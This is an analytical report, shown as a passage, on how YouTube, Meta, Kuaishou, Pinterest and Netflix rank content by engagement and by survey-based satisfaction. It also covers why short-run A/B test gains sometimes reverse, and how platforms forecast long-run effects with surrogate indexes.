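Here each f on the right is the output of one expert, and the g's are the gate's weights, which add up to 1. These weights let the model share what is useful for predicting both clicks and ratings and ignore the rest. In live tests, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and the survey-based satisfaction measure by 3.07% compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network that needed as much computation as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.10% and 1.89%.

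The weights in the fourth step determine how much satisfaction counts. The paper doesn't give the formula, but a weighted product normally raises each prediction to the power of its weight. Suppose the system expects someone to watch video A for 10 minutes with a 20% chance of a high rating, and video B for 5 minutes with a 50% chance. If both weights are 1, B ranks higher, with a score of 2.5 to A's 2.0. If the weight on minutes is 2, A ranks higher, with 20 to B's 12.5. Zhao and colleagues write that the engineers tuned the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They don't publish the weights or say how the engineers chose when the two conflicted.

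### Correcting for position

People click on the first video in a list of suggestions partly because it comes first. A model trained on those clicks will overestimate how good the video is and put it first again, which gets it more clicks.

To break this loop, Zhao and colleagues trained a small second network alongside the main one. Its only inputs are a video's position and the type of device, which is included because position matters differently on a phone and a laptop. During training, the system adds the two networks' outputs to predict whether the person clicked. The small network learns the part of the clicks that position explains, and the main network learns the part that depends on the video and the viewer. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as unknown. To prepare the model for this, the engineers hid the position in a random 10% of the training examples.

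In a hypothetical example, viewers click on one video 10% of the time at the top of the list and on another 6% of the time in fifth place. If the top position doubles the odds of a click compared with the fifth, viewers would click on the first video only about 5.3% of the time in fifth place, so the second is the better recommendation.

In a live test, the correction raised engagement by 0.24%, while giving the main network the position as an input lowered it by 0.07%. The correction makes clicks better evidence of what people want to click on, but it doesn't address misleading thumbnails.

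### From 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics over the previous two years. One counted all time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but the company had not decided how to calculate it. Besides recommendations, the metrics influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators.

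By 2024 YouTube had replaced the ranking formula with one that a machine learns. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that takes the predictions of clicks, watch time and so on, and estimates how much satisfaction will follow over a person's subsequent use of YouTube. It ranks videos by

score = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) × lift

where p₁ is the chance that a viewer who looks at the suggestion clicks on it, and p₂ is the chance that the viewer gives up on the list at that point. The lift is the additional satisfaction the model expects after a click compared with after giving up. The comparison matters because someone who ignores the suggestions may still find a good video through the homepage or a search.

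When the researchers set the value of giving up to zero, the suggestions beside videos appeared to improve by 0.2%, but the main satisfaction metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%. The suggestions had been credited with satisfaction that people would have found elsewhere on the site, much as Instagram's old system credited notifications with visits that would have happened anyway.

The first version of the learned function improved the main metric by 0.21% over the old formula, and a later refinement added 0.66%. Wu and colleagues describe the goal as long-term satisfaction, but their tests lasted on the order of weeks. The model learns from the past few days of behavior, so it can learn that a video leads to a good evening of viewing but not that a year of such evenings makes people tired of YouTube.

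YouTube's system still uses clicks. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes how YouTube adapted a large language model to find candidate videos. The model learns to predict which videos people clicked on, and a "handcrafted reward" determines which clicks it learns from most. The paper doesn't disclose what the reward contains. In a 2025 interview, YouTube director Todd Beaupré said the company tries to understand how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" (reported in *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Search Engine Journal, 2025).

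YouTube still used valued watch time as one of its metrics in September 2026. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, taught YouTube's models to predict which actions go together, such as clicking on a video and saving it. When YouTube applied this approach to notifications, it sent 7.21% fewer of them, while daily active users rose by 0.17% and valued watch time by 0.19%. On the homepage, valued watch time rose by 0.05% in each of two tests. The rise in daily active users is a figure related to retention, which YouTube's researchers rarely publish, but its confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 0.32%. The notification test measured the benefit of better predictions, so it doesn't show whether valued watch time is a better target than watch time.

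### How much the surveys changed

YouTube's public statements don't make clear how far satisfaction has replaced watch time. In late 2017 Arab News reported that maximizing viewing time was still the company's chief goal. In 2019 YouTube would not tell Bergen and Shaw whether it had abandoned watch time. In 2021, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's VP Of Engineering Just Answered Creators' Recommendation Algorithm FAQs*, Goodrow said that satisfaction was the most important thing for recommendations "after responsibility". He added that people are generally more satisfied when they watch more of a video. If satisfaction and watch time usually rise together, adding surveys will change few recommendations. Valued watch time also still rewards length, since ten minutes rated five stars count twice as much as five minutes with the same rating.

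Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disputes YouTube's claim that it optimizes for satisfaction. It argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites the paper by Zhao and colleagues as evidence of a trade-off between the two. The paper shows that engagement remained in YouTube's ranking formula, but it doesn't give the weights, so it can't show whether YouTube favored engagement or satisfaction. It therefore supports neither Mozilla's claim nor a strong version of YouTube's.

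Mozilla also studied the buttons that let viewers reject recommendations. It used data from 22,722 volunteers on more than 567 million recommended videos, and surveyed 2,757 participants about whether they felt in control. This kind of study can test whether YouTube respects an explicit request, but it provides less evidence about how the system treats the great majority of videos, on which viewers express no opinion.

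Other outside evidence is also indirect. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube steers people toward videos with high engagement, especially in Shorts, its feed of short videos. A system that maximized satisfaction could produce the same pattern, because people tend to like and comment on videos they enjoy. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand caution that drawing valid conclusions about the system from such audits is harder than it looks.

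YouTube could answer the question by ranking recommendations for a holdout group by watch time alone and reporting how often that group and other users return after a year. Apart from Goodrow's figures on the demotion of tabloid-style videos, its public accounts contain almost no results that extend beyond a few weeks, so it is uncertain whether the surveys improved retention enough to justify their use or whether YouTube adopted them for other reasons, such as McFadden's worry about wasted evenings. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommendations team, told Arab News in 2017 that he feared YouTube would not act against misinformation until public outcry became severe or its existing methods began to reduce watch time.

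## Using survey answers to rank content

Platforms commonly survey users about single items, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. Since late 2025, Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have each described how they use the answers to rank content. Meta and Kuaishou also published small measured effects on retention, which YouTube's accounts of its surveys don't include.

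### From a few answers to a score for every video

Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views, but the ranking system has to score every video it might show.

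A platform first has to decide whom to ask, and when. Likes and comments come mostly from a small share of very active users, but a company can survey a random sample. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it never asks people who swipe away at once. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, instead used survey answers about randomly chosen videos, including ones the person had skipped.

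Most people ignore the survey question, and those who answer aren't typical. Suppose an app asks 1,000 frequent and 1,000 occasional users whether a video matched their interests. Forty frequent users answer, and 32 say yes. Ten occasional users answer, and four say yes. The plain average is 36 out of 50, or 72%. But each frequent user who answered represents 25 people and each occasional user represents 100, so the corrected figure is 60%.

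Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for age, region, activity and time on the platform in this way. The correction works only for differences the company can observe. If annoyed users of every age and region refuse to answer, the corrected average will still be too high.

As YouTube does with its star ratings, the company then trains a model to predict the answers it doesn't have. Finally, it adds the prediction to the ranking formula. Bakhshi and colleagues publish the rule they used, in which p is the predicted chance of a favorable answer:

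- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), so worse predictions bring larger penalties.
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

With invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.5 for β, a video that scores 1.00 on the other terms but has a p of 0.20 drops to 0.91. Another that scores 0.97 on those terms but has a p of 0.80 rises to 0.99 and overtakes it. The survey prediction can change the order, but the other terms still make up most of each score.

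### Meta's model for Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which helps rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks users in randomly selected viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and collects thousands of answers a day on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers because some users are more likely to respond than others, and converts each one to a yes or no.

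The survey model is small because it builds on the main ranking model. Its inputs include the main model's predictions of what the user will do, plus information about the user and the video. It might learn, for example, that videos people will probably finish but not share often get poor survey answers. It can learn such patterns from a few thousand answers, but would need far more to learn people's tastes from scratch.

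Meta compared the model with an older heuristic that sorted content into predefined interest clusters and identified which clusters a user had engaged with before. Mengxi Lv and colleagues, who built the model, describe the heuristic in an abstract on the *Wednesday Poster Session* page for the September 2025 ACM RecSys conference.

When the heuristic predicted that a video would match someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that the method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

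Together, the three measures imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched the viewer's interests. Approximate results per 1,000 rated videos are below.

| | Old heuristic | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos it labeled a match | 370 | 410 |
| Labels that were right | 180 | 260 |
| Matches it missed | 210 | 130 |

The heuristic was a weak baseline. Assuming that no video matched would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristic. The comparison also doesn't show that survey answers are a better guide than watch time or likes, because Meta changed both the data and the method, replacing a crude rule with a trained model. A fairer test would train the same model once on survey answers and once on watch time, and check both against new survey answers.

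Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says every launched use of the model also improved its most important retention metric, but its post doesn't give the size of that improvement or the length of the test.

Higher ratings are the least surprising of these results, since the model is designed to find videos people will rate highly. They show that the model works as intended, but not that showing people videos they rate higher makes Facebook better for them.

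### Whether survey-based ranking brings people back

In 2024 there was little public evidence that ranking by survey answers improved retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other models didn't, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the platform measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues added, "We do not know of any clear public evidence on this point."

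Pinterest's "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals", which it produced with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, sounds more confident. It states, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today, that platforms can increase retention further by adding quality scores and item-level surveys to predicted engagement. But that passage appears word for word in the abstract of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom worked at Pinterest. The guide's claim about surveys therefore rests on what platforms said at the workshop, so the guide is not a second source of evidence.

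The newer tests add some numbers. Kuaishou ran its test in two parts of its service.

| | Length of test | Retention | Users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Not stated | Higher, no figure | High ratings +5.4% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days | Seven-day measure +0.042% and +0.043% | "Satisfied" answers +0.9% and +0.5% |

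An increase of 0.030% is tiny, at three additional sessions for every 10,000, but it is probably real because the confidence interval, 0.004% to 0.056%, excludes zero. Some of Kuaishou's gain may instead come from the capacity its new system added to the ranking model, which could have improved the predictions by itself.

None of these tests shows a long-run effect. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results in *Retentive Relevance* "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Long-Term User Value". The 2024 statement therefore needs only a small correction. There is now public evidence that survey-based ranking slightly raises retention within two weeks, but still none that it does so over a year.

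In the survey tests, engagement rose along with users' ratings, so the companies didn't have to give up engagement to improve ratings. This makes surveys attractive to a company, but the tests can't show whether it would keep a survey model that lowered engagement. Social Media Today warns that publicly listed companies may find it hard to withstand temporary losses like those from demoting clickbait on Facebook and tabloid-style videos on YouTube.

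### How well models predict the answers

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

Predictions of survey answers can still improve a feed. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, then out of two videos, the one with the higher prediction will get the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a platform shows only the 1% of videos with the highest predictions, their average rating will be about half a standard deviation above the average for all videos, a noticeable difference.

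For any one person, however, many predictions will be wrong. Bakhshi and colleagues set their threshold for penalties so that the model would be right about 60% of the time, and accepted that viewers would want more of many of the penalized videos. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently for different topics, such as cats and politics, or for different users. Meta lists people with little history on the platform among those it still needs to serve better.

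Pinterest reduced the problem by predicting something easier. According to a Pinterest engineering post by Kapil, Giemza and colleagues at the end of 2025, the company asked users, "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" (A pin is an image that someone has saved to the site.) It collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images and averaged them, so that one person's unusual taste or accidental rating would matter less. It then trained a model to predict which of two images in the same category had the higher average. Five categories of 1,000 images each give about 2.5 million such pairs, although they all come from the same 5,000 averages.

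The resulting score is the same for every viewer. Kapil and colleagues argue that this method suits visual appeal because people disagree only moderately about what looks appealing. They think a company should pay trained reviewers to judge clear rule violations, and that an average over users would mean little for personal relevance.

Pinterest uses the score in its main feed, its search results and its lists of related images. It reports fewer sessions in which people came across low-quality content and more in which they found what they were looking for, but gives no figure for retention. The survey left out poor images to spare users from seeing them, so the model had to extrapolate its scores for the worst content. The survey also covered only how images look, so a beautiful photograph that links to a useless page would get a good score.

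### Ratings of single items and of the whole product

User value concerns the product as a whole, but the surveys that feed these models cover one item at a time. Companies also run user-level surveys about a person's overall experience or state of mind.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook asked users whether they thought the company cared about them, and even significant product changes usually made no detectable difference to their answers. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change measurably.

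Part of the difficulty is that small changes take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations, a company needs about 157,000 answers in each group. If 2% of people respond, it must ask almost 8 million people per group. Only the largest platforms can do that, and even they can't do it for every change they test.

Such results don't prove that feeds have no effect on well-being. An average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for a tenth of users, such as people with an eating disorder who see many diet videos, and none for the rest. People in an experiment also use other apps. And like Facebook's clickbait holdout, the experiment doesn't measure any change in what everyone posts.

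Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that researchers should stop trying to settle whether social media as a whole harms well-being, because the measures aren't sensitive enough. He favors narrower outcomes that experiments have changed, such as bullying and misinformation. This is sensible advice for an engineer who needs a result, but it leaves open whether many small improvements in ratings add up to a product people are glad to have in their lives, since someone can rate each of a hundred videos highly and still think they watched too many.

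Some workshop participants suggested asking users about a whole session, which falls between the two kinds of survey. Bakhshi and colleagues also list this as future work, because their own question covers only one recommendation.

### What a survey can correct

Surveys work best for detecting regret that people notice quickly and are willing to report. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, gives the example of a car crash that people can't look away from. A system that learns from attention will show them more crashes, but most will say no if asked whether they want to see another. Iyer calls this the difference between what people want and what they "want to want".

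Some evidence suggests that survey models reduce bad experiences as well as improve survey ratings. *USM* (2024) describes a platform that trained a model on survey answers to limit inappropriate content. After launch, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. In the test by Bakhshi and colleagues, reported content fell by 1.36%. These figures are more persuasive than a rise in survey ratings because people file reports without being asked.

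Regret that comes later is harder to detect. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears during the video and records people's immediate experience, which Li and colleagues consider a strength. But someone halfway through a funny clip doesn't yet know that they will watch eighty in a row, and no one asks them the next day whether they regret it.

The wording of the question matters as much as the timing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) lists survey responses as clear signals of what people prefer and clicks as ambiguous ones. The comparison is fair, but how clear an answer is depends on the question. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that when a scale runs from 1 to 5, people rarely choose anything below a 4. YouTube once dealt with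 this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Some survey questions mostly avoid these problems. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a model trained on people's answers about whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life, which they presumably know. Whether a video was worth their time is a matter of judgment, and the company chooses what to ask them to judge.

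Bakhshi and colleagues show how a company might choose a survey question. They tested three questions in 18 countries, collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each, and checked which answers best predicted whether a person would return the next day. Without survey answers, their statistical model predicted this correctly 78.0% of the time.

| Question | Accuracy with the answer added |
|---|---|
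| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

Only the first question made a significant difference. Meta uses the second for Reels and reports higher retention there. The two findings are compatible, because an answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether the viewer returns the next day, even if a whole feed of better-matched videos brings people back.

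The question that won this comparison is also the one least related to user value. Someone who opens an app forty times a day and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer "very likely". They could object if asked whether a video was worth their time, but a company that selects questions by how well they predict return visits would drop that question. The survey would then add little to the company's retention figures.

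Companies can also choose a survey question because it will produce a result they already want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Facebook also tested using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in 15 days. Many people would approve of reducing misinformation, but in such cases the company has decided what to demote before it asks, and it uses the survey mainly to give users a reason they will accept.

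## How often short-run gains reverse, and how platforms forecast it

The reversals described so far come from companies that run thousands of experiments a year, so they could be typical or very unusual. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the views of practitioners from 15 platforms, who agreed that a change's long-run effect usually has the same sign as its short-run effect. The practitioners also think reversals look more common in the public literature than they are, because reversals are more interesting.

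The practitioners also agreed that reversals cluster in certain areas, including changes to how a system treats the quality or relevance of content, as in the cases at Facebook, YouTube and Bing. Reversals also cluster in games, where a company can raise revenue by pressing players harder to pay and then lose it when they quit.

Airbnb found that the results of its pricing algorithm tests can reverse even if no customer changes their behavior. Suppose a new algorithm raises the price of nights that are still months away and cuts the price of nights in the coming week. At the start of a test, hosts lose early bookings and gain few last-minute ones, because most of the next week's nights sold long ago at the old prices. The unsold nights reach their discounted final week only months later, and then they fill up. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months.

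### Tests at Netflix and Microsoft

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, which included 1,098 new versions. For each version, they checked whether a forecast from the first 14 days would have led to the same launch decision as the average result over 63 days. The decisions matched about 95% of the time.

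However, matching is easy when most changes have no measurable effect. The forecast identified 65% of the versions that would have been launched based on the two-month results, and 79% of the versions it selected were correct. The three percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions.

| | Two-month result: launch | Two-month result: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week forecast: launch | 62 | 17 |
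| Two-week forecast: don't launch | 33 | 888 |

A manager who never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time.

None of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the forecast was significantly harmful over two months, which is better evidence that reversals are rare there. But the two-month average includes the first two weeks, which can hide a later loss. If a change raises viewing by 1% for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.25% for the next 49, the average is still slightly positive. Two months is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to react fully to ads. Netflix also chooses its own catalog, so it has no equivalent of the publishers who post clickbait on Facebook.

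Microsoft's evidence is older and less formal. In 2012 Kohavi and colleagues wrote that they could not find a single experiment in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other "due to these effects". They meant novelty effects, when people try a new feature out of curiosity, and primacy effects, when experienced users need time to adjust to a change. Sigerson and colleagues quote the sentence without its last four words, which makes it sound broader than it is. Kohavi and colleagues can't have meant to rule out reversals caused by worse content, since they describe the Bing bug in the same paper and treat its extra revenue as temporary. They also report that significant effects grow over time more often than they shrink.

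### Engagement ranking and chronological feeds

Platforms that have tested removing engagement ranking found that people without it ended up using the platform less, which suggests that engagement ranking as a whole does not drive people away.

Twitter ran one of the longest tests of feed ranking. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), in June 2016 Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group with a chronological feed and another 4% to a group with algorithmic recommendations. It assigned new accounts the same way and kept each account in its group for life. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which the control group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, so the effect of ranking had not worn off after years. The number of posts seen doesn't measure return visits, but those also fell in other platforms' long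 chronological tests.

The best-documented experiments, run in 2020, cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some consenting users' usual feeds with chronological ones. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December.

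Some accounts greatly exaggerate how much the chronological feed reduced time spent. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* says it cut daily time by 73%. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* correctly reports that participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21% (1 − 1.37 ÷ 1.73). The primer also reports that participants with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so some of the lost time went to other feeds that rank by engagement.

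These tests show that the platforms' ranking keeps people better than a much cruder method does, but not that giving engagement even more weight would keep more people. Facebook's clickbait holdout comes closer to testing that, because it changed only a few terms in the same formula. After two years, the more engaging feed was doing worse.

The quality terms in the usual ranking may also explain part of the difference, since the amount of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by 69% under the chronological feed. Like the clickbait holdout, these tests couldn't show how changing the feed for everyone would affect what people post.

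### Why the figures may understate the harm

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. The existing long tests are also unrepresentative, because teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large in either direction.

Stopping tests early hides some reversals. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, since it is better to drop the idea quickly and try another. This is sensible for most changes, but a company that always follows it will miss those that hurt at first and help later, as Facebook's cut in notifications did.

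Short tests also mostly measure heavy users. Someone who visits every day is certain to enter a seven-day test, while someone who visits on about one day in 30 has a 21% chance. If a service has equal numbers of both, daily visitors will make up 83% of the people in the test. The participants in the Facebook experiment were heavy users too, as the 73% figure shows. A change that discourages occasional visitors can look good in such a sample.

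Reversals could be rare among all tests but more common among launches, because most tests never find a significant effect that could reverse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests find a significant gain, the company launches all 100 changes, and 10 of the gains later reverse. Those 10 reversals are 1% of the tests but 10% of the launches.

Finally, many small losses can add up without any test detecting them. If a company makes 500 launches in a year, and each raises clicks but lowers return visits by 0.01%, return visits fall by about 5% in total. Meta's survey-based ranking test, which detected a 0.03% rise in sessions per user, would have missed any one of these losses. Sigerson and colleagues left the combined effect of many changes out of their paper, so the agreement that reversals are rare applies only to single changes. Withholding everything a team built from a group of users could reveal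 the total loss, but teams typically run these holdouts for only six to twelve months.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that lost cookies, survivorship bias and apparent trends can distort the results of longer tests. Survivorship bias occurs when analysts study only the people who are left, as in the survey about ads on Facebook. Because of these distortions, a long test may show a false reversal or a false lasting gain.

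### A test misled by a changing mix of users

A gain can also reverse without any user learning or changing their mind. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how, using a model of a service that gains and loses users in every period.

Half of the newcomers belong to a segment that the recommendations suit well, and half to one that they suit badly. Let q be the quality of the recommendations for a segment, for example the share of recommended items that people click. Let e be a person's inclination to stay for private reasons, such as having free time. The chance that this person leaves in a given period is

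(1 − q)(1 − e)

In Ma's main example, half of each segment's newcomers have an e of 0.75 and the rest have an e of 0.25. At first, q is 0.75 for well-served users and 0.25 for poorly served ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a period is a month and that 9,000 people join each month, 4,500 in each segment. The service then settles at 48,000 well-served users and 16,000 poorly served ones, because at those sizes each segment loses 4,500 people a month, as many as join.

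A new algorithm raises q for poorly served users from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for well-served users from 0.75 to 0.70.

| | Before | During a one-month test | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Share of users leaving each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Well-served users | 48,000 | 48,000 | 40,421 |
| Poorly served users | 16,000 | 16,000 | 21,333 |
| All users | 64,000 | 64,000 | 61,754 |

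In the test, recommendations are better and fewer users leave, so the company launches the algorithm. In the long run, average quality is lower than before and the service has 3.5% fewer users.

The average length of a stay explains the difference. The average stay rose from 3.6 to 4.7 months for poorly served newcomers (a gain of 1.2 months before rounding) and fell from 10.7 to 9.0 months for well-served ones, a loss of 1.7. Since equal numbers of both arrive, the loss outweighs the gain. A one-month test misses this because it counts only one month's departures. The monthly share of poorly served users who leave drops immediately from 28.1% to 21.1%. Among well-served users, it rises only from 9.4% to 11.1%, but the increase recurs in every month of a long stay.

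In Ma's simulation, the number of users grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh. If each period is a month, even a six-month test could end with the new algorithm ahead.

The model is theoretical, and Ma doesn't show that any real service has followed this path. The reversal also requires quality to rise for one segment by more than nine times the percentage by which it falls for the other, which is unusual. In this example, it rises by 75% and falls by 6.25%. An analyst who looked at each segment separately would see the warning sign in the first month, but it wouldn't show in the overall averages that managers usually look at.

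### Forecasting from the first weeks

The simplest forecast of a change's long-run effect on a metric is its short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Practitioners call this an autosurrogate, and Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to beat. It works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for revenue when a company can trade engagement for money. Some metrics have no short-run version. For example, a one-week test can't measure how many people are active at least once a month.

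The conversion factor matters most for retention. On social media, a ranking change's effect on daily active users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along the same kind of curve as ad blindness, a two-week test will measure about 28% of the final effect. To estimate the rest, the analyst has to multiply the result by 3.6, which multiplies its random error by the same amount.

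A surrogate index is a more elaborate forecast that combines several short-run measurements. The analyst first uses past records to fit a formula that predicts each person's long-run outcome from their early behavior. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested at Netflix uses one metric, measured on each of the first 14 days:

predicted outcome = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Each Y is the metric on one day, and the records determine each β. The estimated long-run effect is the test group's average prediction minus the control group's.

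Suppose records show that people's long-run viewing, in minutes per day, is 5 plus 0.2 times their daily viewing in the first week plus 0.5 times their daily viewing in the second. The control group watches 40 minutes a day in both weeks, while the test group watches 44 in the first and 41 in the second. The index forecasts a gain of 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 minutes a day, compared with an average gain of 2.5 over the two weeks. The forecast is lower because the index puts less weight on the first week, when curiosity may have inflated viewing.

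Netflix's forecast missed about a third of the good changes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile. A company would need about 53% more two-week tests to find the same gains and could fit in up to four times as many. Their calculation assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the gains from separate changes add up.

### What a surrogate index assumes

An index fitted to past records is reliable only under two assumptions that the records can't guarantee:

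- **Surrogacy.** The change affects the long-run outcome only through the early behavior in the formula. Two people who behaved the same way for two weeks must have the same prospects, whichever version they saw.
- **Comparability.** Early behavior predicts the long-run outcome in the new test as it did in the old records.

Clickbait violates the surrogacy assumption because people with the same number of clicks can have different futures. Someone who clicks on 20 disappointing articles in two weeks is more likely to stop using the platform than someone who clicks on 20 good ones, but the formula predicts the same future for both. This makes the forecast weakest for changes to content quality, where reversals are most likely. Surrogacy is also doubtful for any permanent change, because the new version goes on affecting people after the first two weeks.

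*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found violations of both assumptions in records of 196 experiments at DoorDash, an American delivery company. If surrogacy held, the effect of a change would follow the same trend as the metric, but the metrics fluctuated while the effects were much steadier.

Hartog and colleagues therefore forecast from past effects instead of individual behavior. Their method takes a new test's effect on days 6 to 19, finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar course, and uses those experiments to predict the new test's effect on day 55. In trials on later DoorDash experiments, it was more accurate than two methods that forecast the metric's level. But it needs many finished long experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have.

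Pandora's 21-month ad experiment provided a direct check on estimates from records. According to Sigerson and colleagues, researchers compared the experiment's results with estimates of ads' long-term effects from a range of standard statistical methods that don't rely on random assignment. Some of these methods used detailed information about listeners or followed the same people over time. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. That could happen if, for instance, advertisers most wanted to reach devoted listeners, who would then hear more ads and also listen more. The comparison didn't test a surrogate index, but an index fitted to records must also separate causes from differences among people.

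A biased forecast can still support good decisions, since a manager may only need to know whether a change helps or hurts. Two organizations told Sigerson and colleagues that the indexes they had fitted to records closely tracked the long-run results of experiments. However, such checks often include too few long experiments to expose a flaw. An index's margin of error can also understate the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

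### Why correlations across past tests mislead

Even if a company has run many properly randomized experiments, it can get the wrong answer by simply checking whether the changes that raised clicks also raised retention.

Random assignment never produces perfectly equal groups. The treated group includes a few more enthusiasts in some tests and a few less in others. Enthusiasts click more and return more, so even if none of the changes had any effect, a chart of all the tests would still show clicks and retention rising together.

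This luck can reverse the apparent relationship. Suppose that each one-unit rise in clicks that a change causes lowers return visits by 0.5 units, but that people who naturally click one unit more return 0.3 units more. If luck accounts for 80% of the variation in the measured effects on clicks, the slope across past tests will be

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.3 = +0.14

The company would conclude that raising clicks improves retention, when it does the opposite.

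Bigger experiments reduce the problem. Analysts can also split each test's users into two random halves, then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the slope relating the two effects across tests has the right sign, although it will be too close to zero without a further correction.

Netflix has also used past tests to compare launch rules by the results they would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares a new proxy metric with the existing one on 123 earlier tests, measuring success by the metric the company ultimately cares about. The paper reports that the new proxy did better and that Netflix had since computed it for 257 tests.

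A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams try to raise it, as Goodhart's law warns. One of Sigerson and colleagues' practitioners gave an example. In past tests, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but that rise no longer predicts one on day 60, because the earlier changes had raised engagement by other means.

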